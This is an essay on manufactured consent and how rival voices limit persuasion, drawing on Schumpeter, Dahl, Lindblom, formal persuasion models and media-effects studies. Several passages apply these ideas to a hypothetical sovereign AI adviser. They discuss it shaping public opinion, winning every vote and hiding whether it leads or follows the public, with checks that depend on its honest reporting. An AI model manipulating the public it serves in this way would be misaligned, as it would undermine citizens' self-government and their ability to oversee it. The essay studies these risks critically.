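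Schumpeter argues that most citizens lack definite views on national questions because politics is remote from their daily lives. In a chapter called *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, he observes that a lawyer studies his brief with great care but reads the political claims in his newspaper with very little, because he has no immediate responsibility for the country. People put more disciplined effort into a game of bridge than into politics, since in bridge they soon find out about their mistakes. Schumpeter thinks this inattention to politics lets groups "with an ax to grind" shape the people's will and, within very wide limits, create it.

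Schumpeter thought politicians used the same methods as advertisers, who repeat assertions, attach pleasant associations to a product and avoid awkward subjects. Politicians who stick to facts can still be deceiving people, because they choose which facts to give. Schumpeter called selective but correct information "an attempt to lie by speaking the truth", and the residents' adviser may have attempted this.

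However, Schumpeter thought a want could be genuine even if someone had encouraged it. Shoemakers helped create the desire for shoes, but people who have worn shoes for years know what they want, and most of them insist on getting it. He admitted that even genuine wants come partly from past propaganda, and that a genuine will is hard to tell from a manufactured one.

Schumpeter argued that direct experience limits the power of advertising. A picture of a pretty girl cannot sustain the sales of a bad cigarette for long, because smokers find out that it is bad. He saw "no equally effective safeguard" in politics, where the public cannot safely try out a war and the effects of a policy are hard to interpret. Even with cigarettes, experience is a limited safeguard. Smokers notice a bad taste at once, but for decades most of them did not notice that smoking caused cancer.

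Schumpeter expected people to judge better on matters close to home, so residents should be harder to mislead about their own court than about a treaty. He also accepted that the public may eventually see through a deception. But he argued that history is made in the short run, and that recognizing a deception late cannot undo what people have already agreed to.

### What competition does

Schumpeter's alternative theory reverses the order of the classical one. The voters' main job is to produce a government, which then decides the issues. A country is democratic if its leaders win the power to decide through "a competitive struggle for the people's vote". He considered it an advantage that, under this theory, manufactured will is a normal part of democracy.

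Schumpeter thought that leaders in this struggle take up real desires as well as inventing opinions. A desire such as that of the unemployed for benefits can lie dormant for decades until a politician sees a use for it. Voters can then accept a leader or refuse to re-elect one, but normally have no other control. He thought competition for office also tends to bring a good deal of free discussion and a fairly free press, because challengers have to be able to make their case, but he warned that the connection is not strict. In the previous chapter he had written that people remain ignorant even though information is plentiful, and he did not present a free press as a cure for manipulation.

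It is therefore Ingham, not Schumpeter, who argues that electoral competition prevents dominating control over opinion. Schumpeter even gave reasons to doubt it. He compared party organisations to trade associations, which regulate competition among their members, and noted that a government and its opposition may tacitly leave an issue alone because it is awkward to handle or would divide their supporters. An outsider can take up such an issue, as Richard Cobden perhaps did in nineteenth-century Britain, but Schumpeter found it hard to think of other important examples of people who entered politics just to settle one question.

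Schumpeter also hinted at a limit on manipulation besides experience. In a footnote, he suggests that the limits might be clearer if countries held more referendums, and adds that politicians presumably know why they nearly always oppose them. Politicians who could create any popular will they liked would have no reason to fear a referendum.

Schumpeter did not expect competition to work well everywhere. He set four conditions:

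- Enough able people go into politics.
- Politicians leave some matters, such as the details of a criminal code, to specialists.
- The country has a trained civil service, strong enough to instruct ministers when necessary.
- Voters and politicians show self-control. They resist "the crook and the crank", tolerate opinions they hate and let elected leaders govern between elections.

Schumpeter wanted a civil service that would be a power in its own right, and he approved of independent judges for similar reasons, so he relied on some checks that do not come from the contest for votes. But his call for self-control weakens the checks on elected leaders. He thought voters should not even bombard their representatives with letters, which leaves the winners of an election freer to shape opinion until the next one.

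Schumpeter allowed for a temporary monopoly of leadership in an emergency, like that of a dictator in the early Roman republic, but called a monopoly with no time limit a dictatorship in the modern sense. A singleton would have a monopoly with no time limit, even if it held votes. Schumpeter described a monarch popular enough to defeat any competitor, whose subjects vote against every proposal for change. He refused to call this democracy because there was no machinery for making a challenge effective. Rule by a sovereign AI that won every vote on its proposals would also not be democratic if no one could stand against it.

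### Power that calls up an opponent

John Kenneth Galbraith, an economist who had helped run American price controls during the Second World War, offered a more hopeful theory in *American Capitalism* (1952). A few giant firms dominated many American industries, and standard economics implied that they would exploit everyone else. Galbraith argued that powerful customers and suppliers, rather than competitors, often restrained these firms, and he called this countervailing power.

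Strong trade unions had grown up in steel and car-making, where employers were strongest. Retail chains had become large enough to bargain with manufacturers. In one of Galbraith's examples, the retailer Sears, Roebuck bought tyres from Goodyear at 29 to 40 per cent below the market price. He thought such bargaining power tended to develop by itself, because a powerful firm's high profits reward anyone strong enough to take a share of them.

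This assumes that an opponent can become strong enough. Suppose a challenge to an authority has a 50 per cent chance of success, and success would be worth 10 to the challenger, so the challenge is worth 5 on average. The authority then becomes so powerful that success would be worth 100, but the chance of it falls to 1 per cent. The average gain is now only 1. If making a challenge means giving up something worth 2, people will challenge the weaker authority and leave the stronger one alone. Galbraith's mechanism works only as long as the value of success rises faster than the chance of success falls.

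He knew that opposing power did not always appear. Farm labourers, for example, had found it very hard to organise. He thought governments should help weak groups build bargaining power, and that much American legislation of the 1930s had done so. In such cases a third party, stronger than either side, had to supply the balance. The economist George Stigler objected in 1954 that two powerful parties might divide the gains between them and pass nothing on to the public.

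The theory is also harder to apply to opinion than to prices. A retailer that pays too much for tyres can see the bill and has a reason to resist. But a resident whom an adviser has skilfully talked out of her attachment to the court may feel no loss, and so have no reason to organise.

Galbraith later made a related point in *The Affluent Society* (1958), where he argued that firms increasingly create the wants they go on to satisfy, so that satisfying those wants is weaker evidence that the goods were worth making. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that almost all wants beyond the most basic, including the taste for literature, come from other people, and that this does not make them unimportant. He added that producers together may influence what consumers want, but that no one producer can determine it. This second point is close to Ingham's, and it holds only when many producers sell different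 things. If a single producer made everything and did all the advertising, Hayek could still say that acquired tastes can be worth having, but he could no longer say that no one producer determines them.

### Polyarchy

Dahl and the political scientist Charles Lindblom introduced the term "polyarchy" in 1953 for large-scale representative democracy as it actually exists. Dahl's *On Democracy* (2015 edition) lists the six institutions that define it: elected officials; free, fair and frequent elections; freedom of expression; alternative sources of information; freedom to form independent associations; and citizenship for all adults who live permanently in the country and are subject to its laws. He thought a country needed all six, though a committee or a very small town could do without some of them.

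Dahl's standard for alternative sources of information requires that they exist and that neither the government nor any other single political group trying to influence opinion controls them. He adds that the law must protect them effectively. A country fails this standard if it guarantees press freedom but has no newspapers, or if it has ten newspapers that all belong to the ruling party.

Later in the same chapter, Dahl states the requirement more strictly, saying that no other group "or point of view" should dominate the sources. Ten newspapers with ten owners and one opinion would meet the earlier wording but not this one. Under either wording, it is unclear whether ten newspapers with separate owners would meet the requirement if they all relied on the same AI system for their research.

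Krouse (1982) recounts in *Polyarchy & Participation* that Dahl's early work contrasts dictatorship, which is government by a minority, with polyarchy, which is government by "minorities" rather than by the majority. Elections and constant political competition increase the number and variety of groups whose wishes leaders have to consider. Krouse thinks Dahl's theory is more defensible than Schumpeter's, because Dahl went on treating popular sovereignty and political equality as ideals that existing countries only approach. But he argues that Dahl's description of polyarchy slid into a recommendation of it.

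Dahl acknowledged that leaders influence the public's preferences. In his study of politics in New Haven, Connecticut, quoted by Lukes, he wrote that leaders "also shape preferences" and that schools had subjected almost every adult to some degree of indoctrination. According to Krouse, Dahl's early theory even depended on a kind of agreement among leaders. Dahl believed that politically active people supported democratic rules more firmly than the inactive majority did, and that polyarchy survived partly because the majority usually deferred to them.

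### Can anyone tell who rules?

In the 1950s the sociologists C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter argued that small elites ran the United States and its cities. Dahl replied in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958) that believers in a ruling elite could always rescue their theory. If the visible leaders turned out not to rule, believers could suggest that hidden leaders stood behind them, and if those did not rule either, that others stood behind those.

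Dahl proposed a test for whether an elite rules. A researcher should identify the supposed elite, find important decisions on which its preferences conflicted with those of other groups, and see whether it regularly got its way. The test would miss an elite that had persuaded everyone else to share its preferences, because there would be no disagreements to study. Domhoff, in *Who Rules America?*, complains that Dahl summarily dismissed both Hunter and Mills.

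Dahl saw this and answered with a dilemma. If the manipulated consensus sometimes breaks down, there must be points at which one group proposes and vetoes while everyone else merely responds, and researchers can find these points by studying particular decisions. If it never breaks down, there is no conceivable way to determine who rules and who obeys.

Researchers could study the consensus on closing the local court. Anyone with records from before and after the year of advice could see who had changed whose mind, but not whether the reasons for changing were good.

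Dahl's critics could not solve the problem of perpetual consensus either. Bachrach and Baratz, who thought that he had overlooked the power to keep issues off the agenda, agreed that when everyone seems to accept the existing order, research cannot show whether the consensus is genuine. They suggested leaving the problem to a philosopher. But they also presumed that a consensus is genuine when no one has a grievance, and Lukes objected that this rules out manipulated consensus "by definitional fiat". His objection does not apply to Dahl's dilemma, because Dahl said only that no one could tell whether the consensus was genuine.

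Perpetual consensus is hard to imagine in a country with rival parties, so Dahl could reasonably treat it as a remote possibility. Under a sovereign AI it might be normal. Suppose the AI and the public agree in all of 1,000 votes. We would expect this equally whether the AI followed the public or the public followed the AI, so the record, no matter how many votes it covers, gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

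There would still be a fact about who was in control, in Ingham's sense, and the AI might know it even if no citizen did. The test of arguing for different policies in different towns would work only if the AI cooperated and reported honestly. Citizens' best evidence might come from the AI's first years, when its views and theirs still visibly differed. That evidence would be useful only if someone other than the AI had recorded what people thought before it began advising them.

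### Rivals that agree

Lindblom, himself a theorist of polyarchy, later raised an objection to it. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he argued that leaders respond to what the public wants, but that the public has learned much of what it wants from those same leaders. He called this circularity. It is the same loop as the one between a deferential AI and its public, except that Lindblom's has many competing leaders in place of the AI.

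He thought the circularity was only partial. Politicians and businesses compete fiercely over what he called secondary issues, such as the details of a tax. They have little reason to raise the "grand issues", such as whether large private corporations should exist or how a country should distribute its wealth. Governments of every party depend on business for jobs and investment, and business has far more money to spend on persuasion than most other groups. People therefore hear very little about the grand issues.

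Schumpeter had noticed the same agreement and welcomed it. He wrote that democracy works to full advantage only where all the important interests accept the basic structure of society. Lindblom suspected that the leaders had helped to produce this acceptance. Madison's view that free minds will disagree supports Lindblom's suspicion, since it makes near-unanimity on a difficult question surprising. But people can also agree because the evidence is good, as most now do about smoking and cancer, so agreement alone does not prove indoctrination.

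Lindblom's argument creates a problem for Ingham, who relied on ambition to make some party break with the others. Suppose either of two parties would gain 3 per cent of the vote by attacking a subsidy for banks, but lose 5 per cent because the banks would stop donating. Each party will keep quiet because it wants to win, without any secret agreement between them. A new party with no donations to lose could raise the subject, but it would have little money to make itself heard.

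Edward Herman, an economist, and Noam Chomsky, a linguist, made a similar argument about the press in *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), which takes its title from Lippmann. American news organisations were privately owned and competed with one another, and no censor told them what to print. Herman and Chomsky argued that they still tended to agree on whatever mattered most to the powerful, because they faced similar pressures. Large companies owned them, advertisers paid for them, and officials gave them a cheap, steady supply of news. Organised critics punished coverage that strayed too far, and nearly everyone in the business was hostile to communism.

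To test this, they compared coverage of murdered clergy and religious workers. In 1984 police officers in communist Poland killed a priest, Jerzy Popiełuszko. The *New York Times* ran 78 articles about him. It ran 57 articles on 100 religious victims, including Archbishop Óscar Romero of San Salvador, in Latin American countries that were mostly friendly to the United States.

The comparison is striking but has weaknesses. Poland put the killers on trial, which was extraordinary in a communist country and gave reporters a continuing story. Herman and Chomsky also chose the cases themselves. Still, the shooting of an archbishop while he was saying mass was also a major story, and the gap in coverage is wide enough that the Polish trial probably doesn't explain all of it.

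If they were right, the American press met Dahl's requirement that no single group control it but not his stricter requirement that no single point of view dominate it. They still expected newspapers to carry lively debate wherever powerful people disagreed among themselves. Daniel Hallin's study of the Vietnam War, *The "Uncensored War"* (1986), fits this expectation. He found that coverage grew more critical as disagreement spread within the political establishment.

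### The pluralists' reply

Pluralists can answer that the circularity thesis, like the ruling-elite theory, may be impossible to disprove if its defenders take any conflict as evidence that the issue is secondary and any silence as evidence of indoctrination. They can fairly ask for cases in which the public and leaders wanted different things and public opinion then moved to the leaders' side.

They can also point to subjects that leaders once ignored and later had to face. Votes for women are a good example, because almost no established party wanted to raise the question at first. Dahl notes that the United States already had the other five institutions of polyarchy in the 1830s, when Alexis de Tocqueville visited and took it for a complete democracy. Women could not vote, but many could publish, petition and form associations, and campaigners used these freedoms to change other people's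 minds.

But the example also shows how long rivals can leave a question alone. American women did not win the vote nationally until 1920, and women in France, Belgium and Switzerland did not win it until after the Second World War. Parties in all these countries had competed for decades while half of all adults could not reward a party with their votes for taking their side. Krouse quotes Dahl's assurance that any "active and legitimate group" in American politics will probably make itself heard at some stage, but this offered less to people whom the established parties did not yet regard as legitimate.

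Dahl eventually conceded part of the argument. He and Lindblom wrote in a preface to a 1976 edition of the book in which they had introduced polyarchy that they had been wrong to treat business as just another interest group. This narrowed a dispute that was already limited, because Dahl had always accepted that leaders shape opinion and Lindblom had never claimed that any one leader controlled all of it.

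The evidence on both sides suggests that competition makes it harder for any one group to choose people's opinions for them, but not that it leaves people to form their opinions by themselves. If the residents had heard from two equally skilled advisers, one arguing for closing the court and one for keeping it, most of what they knew would still have come from the advisers, but neither adviser could have counted on a vote of 92 to 8. If each adviser had hoped to appoint the judges of whatever court survived, neither would have had much reason to mention that the residents could elect the judges themselves.

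## How rivalry limits persuasion: three formal models

Real rivals are rarely evenly matched, so it matters how strong the weaker one must be to limit the other's persuasion, whether someone could pay it to keep quiet, and whether hearing both sides would inform the residents better or merely divide them. Three economic models give exact answers, but only under strong assumptions about how people listen. A fourth drops one of those assumptions and lets people prefer news that agrees with them.

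### Sources that never change their minds

Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, imagine a society in which most people change their opinions when they talk to others, but a few "stubborn" ones never do. The stubborn ones might be party leaders or newspapers. An opinion is a number, and people meet at random times. When an ordinary person with opinion x meets someone with opinion y, she moves part of the way towards y:

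new x = (1 − θ)x + θy

The number θ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a resident trusts the person she meets. If θ is 0.1, a resident at 0.2 who meets an adviser at 1 moves to 0.28.

If all the stubborn sources that reach a person, directly or through other people, hold the same opinion, her opinion is certain to converge on theirs. Her initial opinion doesn't matter, and neither does how much time she spends talking to friends, because their opinions are converging on the same one.

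If the stubborn sources disagree, her opinion never settles, but its long-run average is a weighted average of the sources' opinions. When she listens only to the sources, each one's weight is her trust in it multiplied by how often she meets it. In one example from Acemoglu and colleagues, a single person meets a source at 0 and a source at 1 equally often, and each time moves halfway toward the one she meets. Her opinion keeps moving over the whole range between them and averages one half.

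Sources also influence people who don't hear them directly. If two ordinary people stand in a line between a source at 0 and a source at 1, each hears only the nearer source and the other person. The opinion of the person nearer the source at 0 averages 1/3 rather than 0, because the other person passes on some of the influence of the source at 1. The other person's opinion averages 2/3 for the same reason.

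A simplified version without the randomness shows how strong a rival has to be. Let x be the residents' average opinion, where 0 means keeping the court and 1 means closing it. An authority at 1 closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap each week:

next week's x = x + 0.01(1 − x)

If the residents start at 0, the gap after t weeks is 0.99^t. After a year 59 per cent of the gap remains, after about 69 weeks half remains, and after roughly nine years only 1 per cent does. The weekly effect is so small that residents might not notice it, but with no opposing influence their views eventually converge on the authority's position.

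Now add a rival at 0. If the authority's weekly pull is a and the rival's is b, then

next week's x = x + a(1 − x) − bx

Opinion stops moving when the two pulls cancel. Then a(1 − x) = bx, so x = a/(a + b). With a at 1 per cent and b at 0.2 per cent, opinion settles at 0.01/0.012, or about 0.83. The table gives the result for other rivals.

| Rival's weekly pull | Where opinion settles |
|---|---|
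| None | 1 |
| 0.001% | 0.999 |
| 0.087% | 0.92 |
| 0.2% | 0.83 |
| 0.5% | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.50 |

Any rival prevents unanimity, but a very weak one prevents nothing else. If we read x as the share of residents who would vote to close the court, a critic with a fifth of the authority's pull still loses by 83 to 17. The critic has to match the authority's pull to deny it a majority. If closing the court took a two-thirds vote, half the authority's pull would be enough, so a supermajority rule can partly make up for a rival's weakness. Several weak critics can also have the same effect as a stronger one. Five with a pull of 0.2 per cent each equal one with 1 per cent, provided residents have time to listen to all five.

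A critic who never changes position restrains the authority in only one direction. If the authority had wanted to keep the court, a critic at 0 would have helped it. Such a critic also adds no information about whether closing the court is a good idea, because opinion settles at 0.83 either way. This kind of rivalry can stop an authority from getting whatever approval it wants, which protects the vote's value as permission, but it doesn't make the vote better evidence of whether a proposal is good.

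We can treat experience as one more fixed source, except that its position depends on the facts. Suppose that using the court pulls residents 0.2 per cent a week towards 0 if the court works well and towards 1 if it works badly. With the authority at 1, opinion then settles at 0.83 for a good court and at 1 for a bad one. A simple majority closes the court either way, but the size of the majority shows which kind of court it was. If experience had a stronger pull than the authority, the result of the vote would depend on how well the court works.

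The model's listeners never ask why a source keeps repeating itself and never lose trust in it. Real residents might start to discount an adviser who gave the same advice every week for a year, which would make persuasion harder than it is in the model.

An authority could also shift residents' opinions more easily if people ignored anyone whose opinion was too far from their own, as they do in earlier models that Acemoglu and colleagues contrast with theirs. The authority could begin close to the residents' view and lead them away from it in small steps. Once they had moved far enough, they would stop listening to a critic that had stayed at 0. The critic would therefore need to keep its audience from the beginning, because it might be unable to win them back later.

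### The price of silence

A rival also loses all its influence if someone pays it to keep quiet. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, work out when a government can afford to buy the silence of a whole media industry.

In this model, voters cannot yet see whether the government is any good. If it is bad, the press may obtain proof, which all n news outlets then hold. Readers want the story, and the outlets that print it share total revenue of a equally. Staying in office is worth r to the government. It can offer an outlet cash, as Alberto Fujimori's government in Peru did, or a favour such as a regulation that helps the owner's other businesses. Arranging favours is costly and risks exposure, so a benefit worth 1 to the outlet costs the government τ.

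Suppose six newspapers have the proof, the story is worth 10 million dollars, τ is 2 and office is worth 100 million. If a newspaper expects the other five to take the government's money, it can refuse, be the only one to print the story, and earn the full 10 million. All six are in this position, so the government has to offer each of them 10 million, rather than the 1.7 million or so that each would earn if they all printed it. Because τ is 2, each payment costs the government 20 million. Silencing all six costs 120 million, which is more than office is worth.

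In general the cost is nτa, and the government pays only if

n ≤ r/(τa)

In the example, r/(τa) is 5, so the government would buy all the newspapers if there were five, but none if there were six. Buying only some of them would gain it nothing, because one unbought newspaper is enough to inform the voters.

This gives some support to Ingham's conjecture about ambitious politicians, because an agreement to keep quiet is hard to maintain when the last one to hold out gains the most by breaking it. It also means that a rival can be useful without being very persuasive, as long as it has proof that people can check.

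The protection depends on separate ownership. If one company owned all six newspapers, it would earn 10 million in total by printing the story, because its newspapers would be splitting the same readers. By Besley and Prat's reasoning, one payment of 20 million would then silence all six. So n is the number of owners who decide independently, not the number of newspapers. In the example, a merger that reduced six owners to five would be enough for the government to afford to silence the whole industry. Ten newspapers with ten owners would have a similar weakness if they all relied on one AI system for their research, since anyone who could influence that system would need to do so only once.

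Barriers to entry make capture easier because they keep the number of outlets small. The result also holds for subtler bribes, such as rewarding friendly outlets with an interview with the prime minister. The more outlets receive the interview, the less it is worth to each, and with enough outlets it is worth less than being the only one to print the scandal.

Besley and Prat compared these predictions with data from 88 countries. Where the state owned more than 30 per cent of the market among the leading newspapers, the chief executive had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. Where newspaper ownership was concentrated, the average was 10.8 years, compared with 5.3 where it was not. They warn against reading these differences as cause and effect. Causation could also run the other way, since a long-serving ruler has had more opportunity to take over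 newspapers.

The formula also shows when the protection fails. The government could silence 50 newspapers instead of 5 if office were worth ten times as much, or if the story were worth a tenth as much. A newspaper that would lose readers or advertisers by running the story will keep quiet without compensation, and adding more newspapers like it will not help. Lindblom made this point about the grand issues. The model also leaves out force, since its government has to compensate newspapers for their silence and a government that could close them would not need to.

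### Choosing which evidence will exist

A persuader who cannot hide evidence can still decide what to look for. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge to show how much this helps the persuader.

The judge initially believes there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty. She wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth. He chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but he must by law report the full results honestly. The judge knows what he chose and why.

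If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he runs a perfect test, she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty. He does better with a test that is imperfect in a particular way. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and it also points to guilt for 3/7 of innocent defendants. Among 100 defendants it points to all 30 guilty ones and to 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees such a result, she reasons correctly that

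P(guilty | result) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5

Guilt is now as likely as innocence, so she convicts. She convicts 60 defendants out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

The prosecutor's investigation gives the judge enough information to change her verdicts, but not enough to make more of them correct. If she had acquitted everyone without any evidence, she would have been right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the evidence, she correctly acquits 40 and correctly convicts 30, so she is again right 70 times.

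He cannot raise the conviction rate any further. If the test implicated one more innocent defendant, only 30 of the 61 people implicated would be guilty, and the judge would acquit them all. Evidence can raise or lower a rational judge's belief in guilt, but before seeing it she must expect the increases and decreases to balance, so her beliefs afterwards must average 30 per cent. She convicts only when her belief is at least 50 per cent, so the chance of a conviction is at most 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent.

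This limit on persuasion applies even without a rival. Suppose the residents initially saw a 30 per cent chance that closing the court was a good idea, and would vote to close it if they came to see at least a 50 per cent chance. An adviser in the prosecutor's position could win at most 60 per cent of the time. To win 90 per cent of the time, it would need residents who initially put the chance at 45 per cent or more.

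But the limit assumes that the audience understands how the persuader chose its evidence. A judge who mistook the prosecutor's test for a perfect one would convict every defendant it implicated, so the prosecutor could use a test that implicated all of them. Residents who cannot tell what else their adviser might have studied are closer to this judge than to the rational one, so the rule about averages does not protect them.

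### Adding a defence lawyer

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence lawyer who wants an acquittal whether or not the defendant is guilty. Either lawyer can order any test at no cost, and the judge learns the results. In the only equilibrium, the judge learns the truth, even though neither lawyer cares about it.

To see why, take the 60 defendants whom the prosecutor's test pointed to, of whom 30 are guilty and 30 innocent. The defence can order a further test that separates the two groups, which halves the convictions. In general, while the judge is unsure, the defence gains from another test if she is inclined to convict, since it can only reduce convictions, and the prosecutor gains from one if she is inclined to acquit. One of the lawyers therefore keeps giving her more information until she is certain, and she then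 convicts only the 30 guilty defendants.

This result is much stronger than the one for stubborn sources, where two equally strong sources leave opinion halfway between them, whatever the facts. Here, two equally able lawyers with opposite aims lead the judge to the truth, because each can prove things and she can follow the proof.

The result weakens when the defence is less able. Suppose the defence has only a test that clears half of the innocent and none of the guilty, and decides whether to use it after seeing the prosecutor's results. The prosecutor's best plan is the same as before. His test implicates 60 defendants, the defence clears 15 of them, and the judge convicts the other 45, of whom 15 are innocent. She would have convicted 30 innocent people without a defence lawyer and none with a fully able one.

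*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica 2017) gives a condition under which competing persuaders never reveal less than they would by colluding, whatever their aims. Each persuader must be able to act alone to bring about any feasible outcome that leaves the audience better informed, no matter what the others reveal. The same condition determines whether adding persuaders, or making their aims more opposed, increases disclosure. When it fails, the effect of competition is ambiguous, and persuaders with some combinations of aims may reveal less by competing than by colluding.

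Unequal ability violates the condition. The defence lawyer with the weak test wants to show the judge which of the 60 defendants are innocent, but cannot. The condition can also fail if only the prosecutor has access to the laboratory, or if the defence has to collect separate, unreliable evidence instead of re-examining the prosecutor's. A human critic of a superintelligent adviser might face all these problems at once, unable to repeat the adviser's studies and perhaps unable to understand them.

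The model also assumes that the audience can take in everything without effort, so a persuader can add to what its rivals reveal but cannot take anything away. In practice, a persuader with unlimited time could bury a rival's one good report under a thousand irrelevant ones. The report would still be available, but most residents would never reach it.

Even rivals with equal abilities may share an interest in withholding information. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine the trial of a confessed terrorist where the open question is whether the CIA obtained his confession by torture. The prosecutor wants a conviction and the defence wants an acquittal, but both would prefer that terrorist groups not find out how the CIA interrogates people. The more the lawyers care about keeping this secret, the less the judge may learn, and if they care enough, neither reveals anything.

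There can also be more than one equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which two persuaders with the same aims both reveal a trivial fact and withhold an important one, although they and their audience would be better off if they revealed only the important one. Neither persuader can fix this alone, because neither can withdraw what the other has already revealed. Revealing the important fact as well would make both facts known, which both persuaders strongly dislike.

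### Competing to agree with the reader

The judge in these examples wants the truth, but Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, consider newspaper readers who also want to hear that they were right. A newspaper can please them without lying. When unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 per cent, one newspaper can print "Recession Fears Grow" and quote a gloomy economist, while another prints "Turnaround in Sight" and quotes a cheerful one.

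In the model, readers believe b, the data show d, and the newspaper reports d plus a slant:

slant = φ/(χ + φ) × (b − d)

Here φ measures how much readers dislike news that contradicts them, and χ how much they dislike slant. If φ is zero, readers want only the facts, and even a monopoly newspaper reports them. If φ and χ are equal, the report falls halfway between the data and the readers' belief. For example, if the local court takes 10 weeks to settle a dispute but everyone believes it takes 20, the newspaper will give the impression that it takes 15.

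A second newspaper doesn't reduce the slant. It has the same readers, so it also gives the impression of 15 weeks, and the two compete by cutting their prices. More newspapers would repeat the same slant.

The result changes when readers disagree. Suppose the court is as fast as courts elsewhere, but residents' beliefs about it are spread evenly from 10 weeks slower to 10 weeks faster. A single newspaper that wants to sell to all of them aims at the middle of this range, and so reports the truth. Two newspapers move apart, because the more they differ, the less they have to compete on price. Each slants its news towards a point 1.5 times as far from the middle as its most extreme reader's belief, which here is 15 weeks slower or faster. With φ and χ equal, one reports that the court is 7.5 weeks slower than others and the other that it is 7.5 weeks faster.

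Most residents read one newspaper and are now worse informed than they were under the monopoly. But a resident who reads both can work out the truth, because each newspaper slants by leaving out facts that the other prints. When all readers share a belief, both newspapers omit the same facts, so reading the second one adds nothing. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that variety in readers' beliefs matters more for accuracy than competition does.

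Their model treats readers' beliefs as given. This matters for manufactured consent because independent, competing newspapers would find it profitable to agree that the court was slow if a trusted adviser had already persuaded every resident of it. Residents might then take the newspapers' agreement as confirmation of what the adviser had told them. Adding newspapers by then would help little, though newspapers that already served divided readers might have kept those readers divided.

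Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, explain slant differently and reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, readers judge a newspaper's quality partly by whether its reports fit what they already believe, so newspapers slant the news to look reliable. The slant is milder when readers later get independent evidence of the truth, because a newspaper that misled them then looks unreliable. For example, residents with disputes before the court would soon find out whether it took 10 weeks or 20, and which newspaper had been right. Competition between separately owned outlets can also reduce slant.

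## What happens when rival voices are added or removed

Formal models show how rivals would limit persuasion if people listened in a certain way, but not whether people do listen that way. Real audiences are hard to study because they choose their own sources. People who already dislike a government are more likely to watch an opposition channel, so comparing viewers with non-viewers mostly shows who chooses to watch rather than how the channel affects them. Several economists have avoided this problem by comparing places that could receive a broadcast with similar places that the signal happened not to reach.

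### One independent channel in Russia

When Russia held a parliamentary election in December 1999, the only national television channel independent of the government was NTV, owned by the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky. The other main national channels promoted the government-backed party Unity, which the Kremlin had helped set up that autumn, and attacked its rivals. About three-quarters of the population could receive NTV. The channel had taken over much of its network from a Soviet educational channel, so where its signal reached had little to do with local politics.

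In *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared election results in places with and without access to NTV. They estimated that access cut Unity's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. Unity won about 23 per cent nationally. If the estimate holds everywhere, the party would have won about 30 per cent if nobody could have received NTV and about 21 per cent if everybody could have.

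Places without NTV's signal may still have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. But in a survey that followed individual voters, those who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition, even after accounting for how they had planned to vote a month earlier.

The effect was probably larger because voters had known Unity for only a few months. They might have been harder to turn against a party they had supported for years. NTV also favoured some of Unity's opponents, so the result shows that a second persuader can undo part of the first one's work, but not that NTV's viewers voted more wisely. The state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV in 2001.

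### Radio before and after the Nazis controlled it

In Germany, the Weimar governments and then the Nazis controlled the same radio transmitters. Around the end of the 1920s, the Weimar governments began to broadcast political news that favoured them, while keeping the Nazis largely off the air. Maja Adena, Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and colleagues studied the effects in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), using the location and power of transmitters to work out how well each district could receive the broadcasts.

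While the republic controlled the radio, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was good. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and radio stations began to campaign for him. By the election of 5 March, five weeks later, the effect had reversed, and radio was helping the Nazis. It then helped them recruit party members and later incite ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

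However, the later propaganda did not work everywhere. Adena and colleagues used historical records to identify places where hatred of Jews had long been common and places where it had not. Anti-Semitic broadcasts were most effective where it had been common. Where it had not, they backfired, and places with better reception had fewer anti-Semitic acts than similar places with worse reception. So even a dictatorship that controlled all broadcasting could not persuade every audience. But this limit came from older attitudes, which a regime that lasted for several generations might have worn away.

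The study uses results for whole districts, so it cannot show which individuals changed their minds. The Nazis also beat and jailed their opponents before the March election, though this would bias the results only if the violence was worse where reception was better. German radio did not offer listeners two sides in either period. Under the republic, the government's own propaganda held back a demagogue, which counts against the idea that only independent voices can do so.

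### Removing one voice when another remains

In 2007, the government of Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, refused to renew the licence of RCTV, a popular opposition channel, and a pro-government channel replaced it overnight. Brian Knight and Ana Tribin (2022) found in *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability* that many viewers did not stay with the replacement and that the audience grew for Globovisión, the only remaining opposition channel.

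After the closure, Chávez's approval rating and electoral support both fell in the parts of the country that could receive Globovisión, relative to the parts that could not. The closure had sent viewers from one critical channel to another. This fits Besley and Prat's model, in which a government gains nothing from silencing only some of its critics. But the closure also caused large protests, and anger at the censorship may explain part of the difference, since it could have been stronger in the areas Globovisión served.

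A rival outlet also has to hold people's attention. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, 15 dollars an hour to watch its rival CNN instead during September 2020. They reported in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025) that these viewers learned about events that Fox had hardly covered, and that some of their political opinions became more moderate. The viewers also became more likely to think that Fox would not report it if President Trump did something wrong. Both channels had always been available to them, but most went back to Fox once the payments stopped, and much of the change in their opinions faded.

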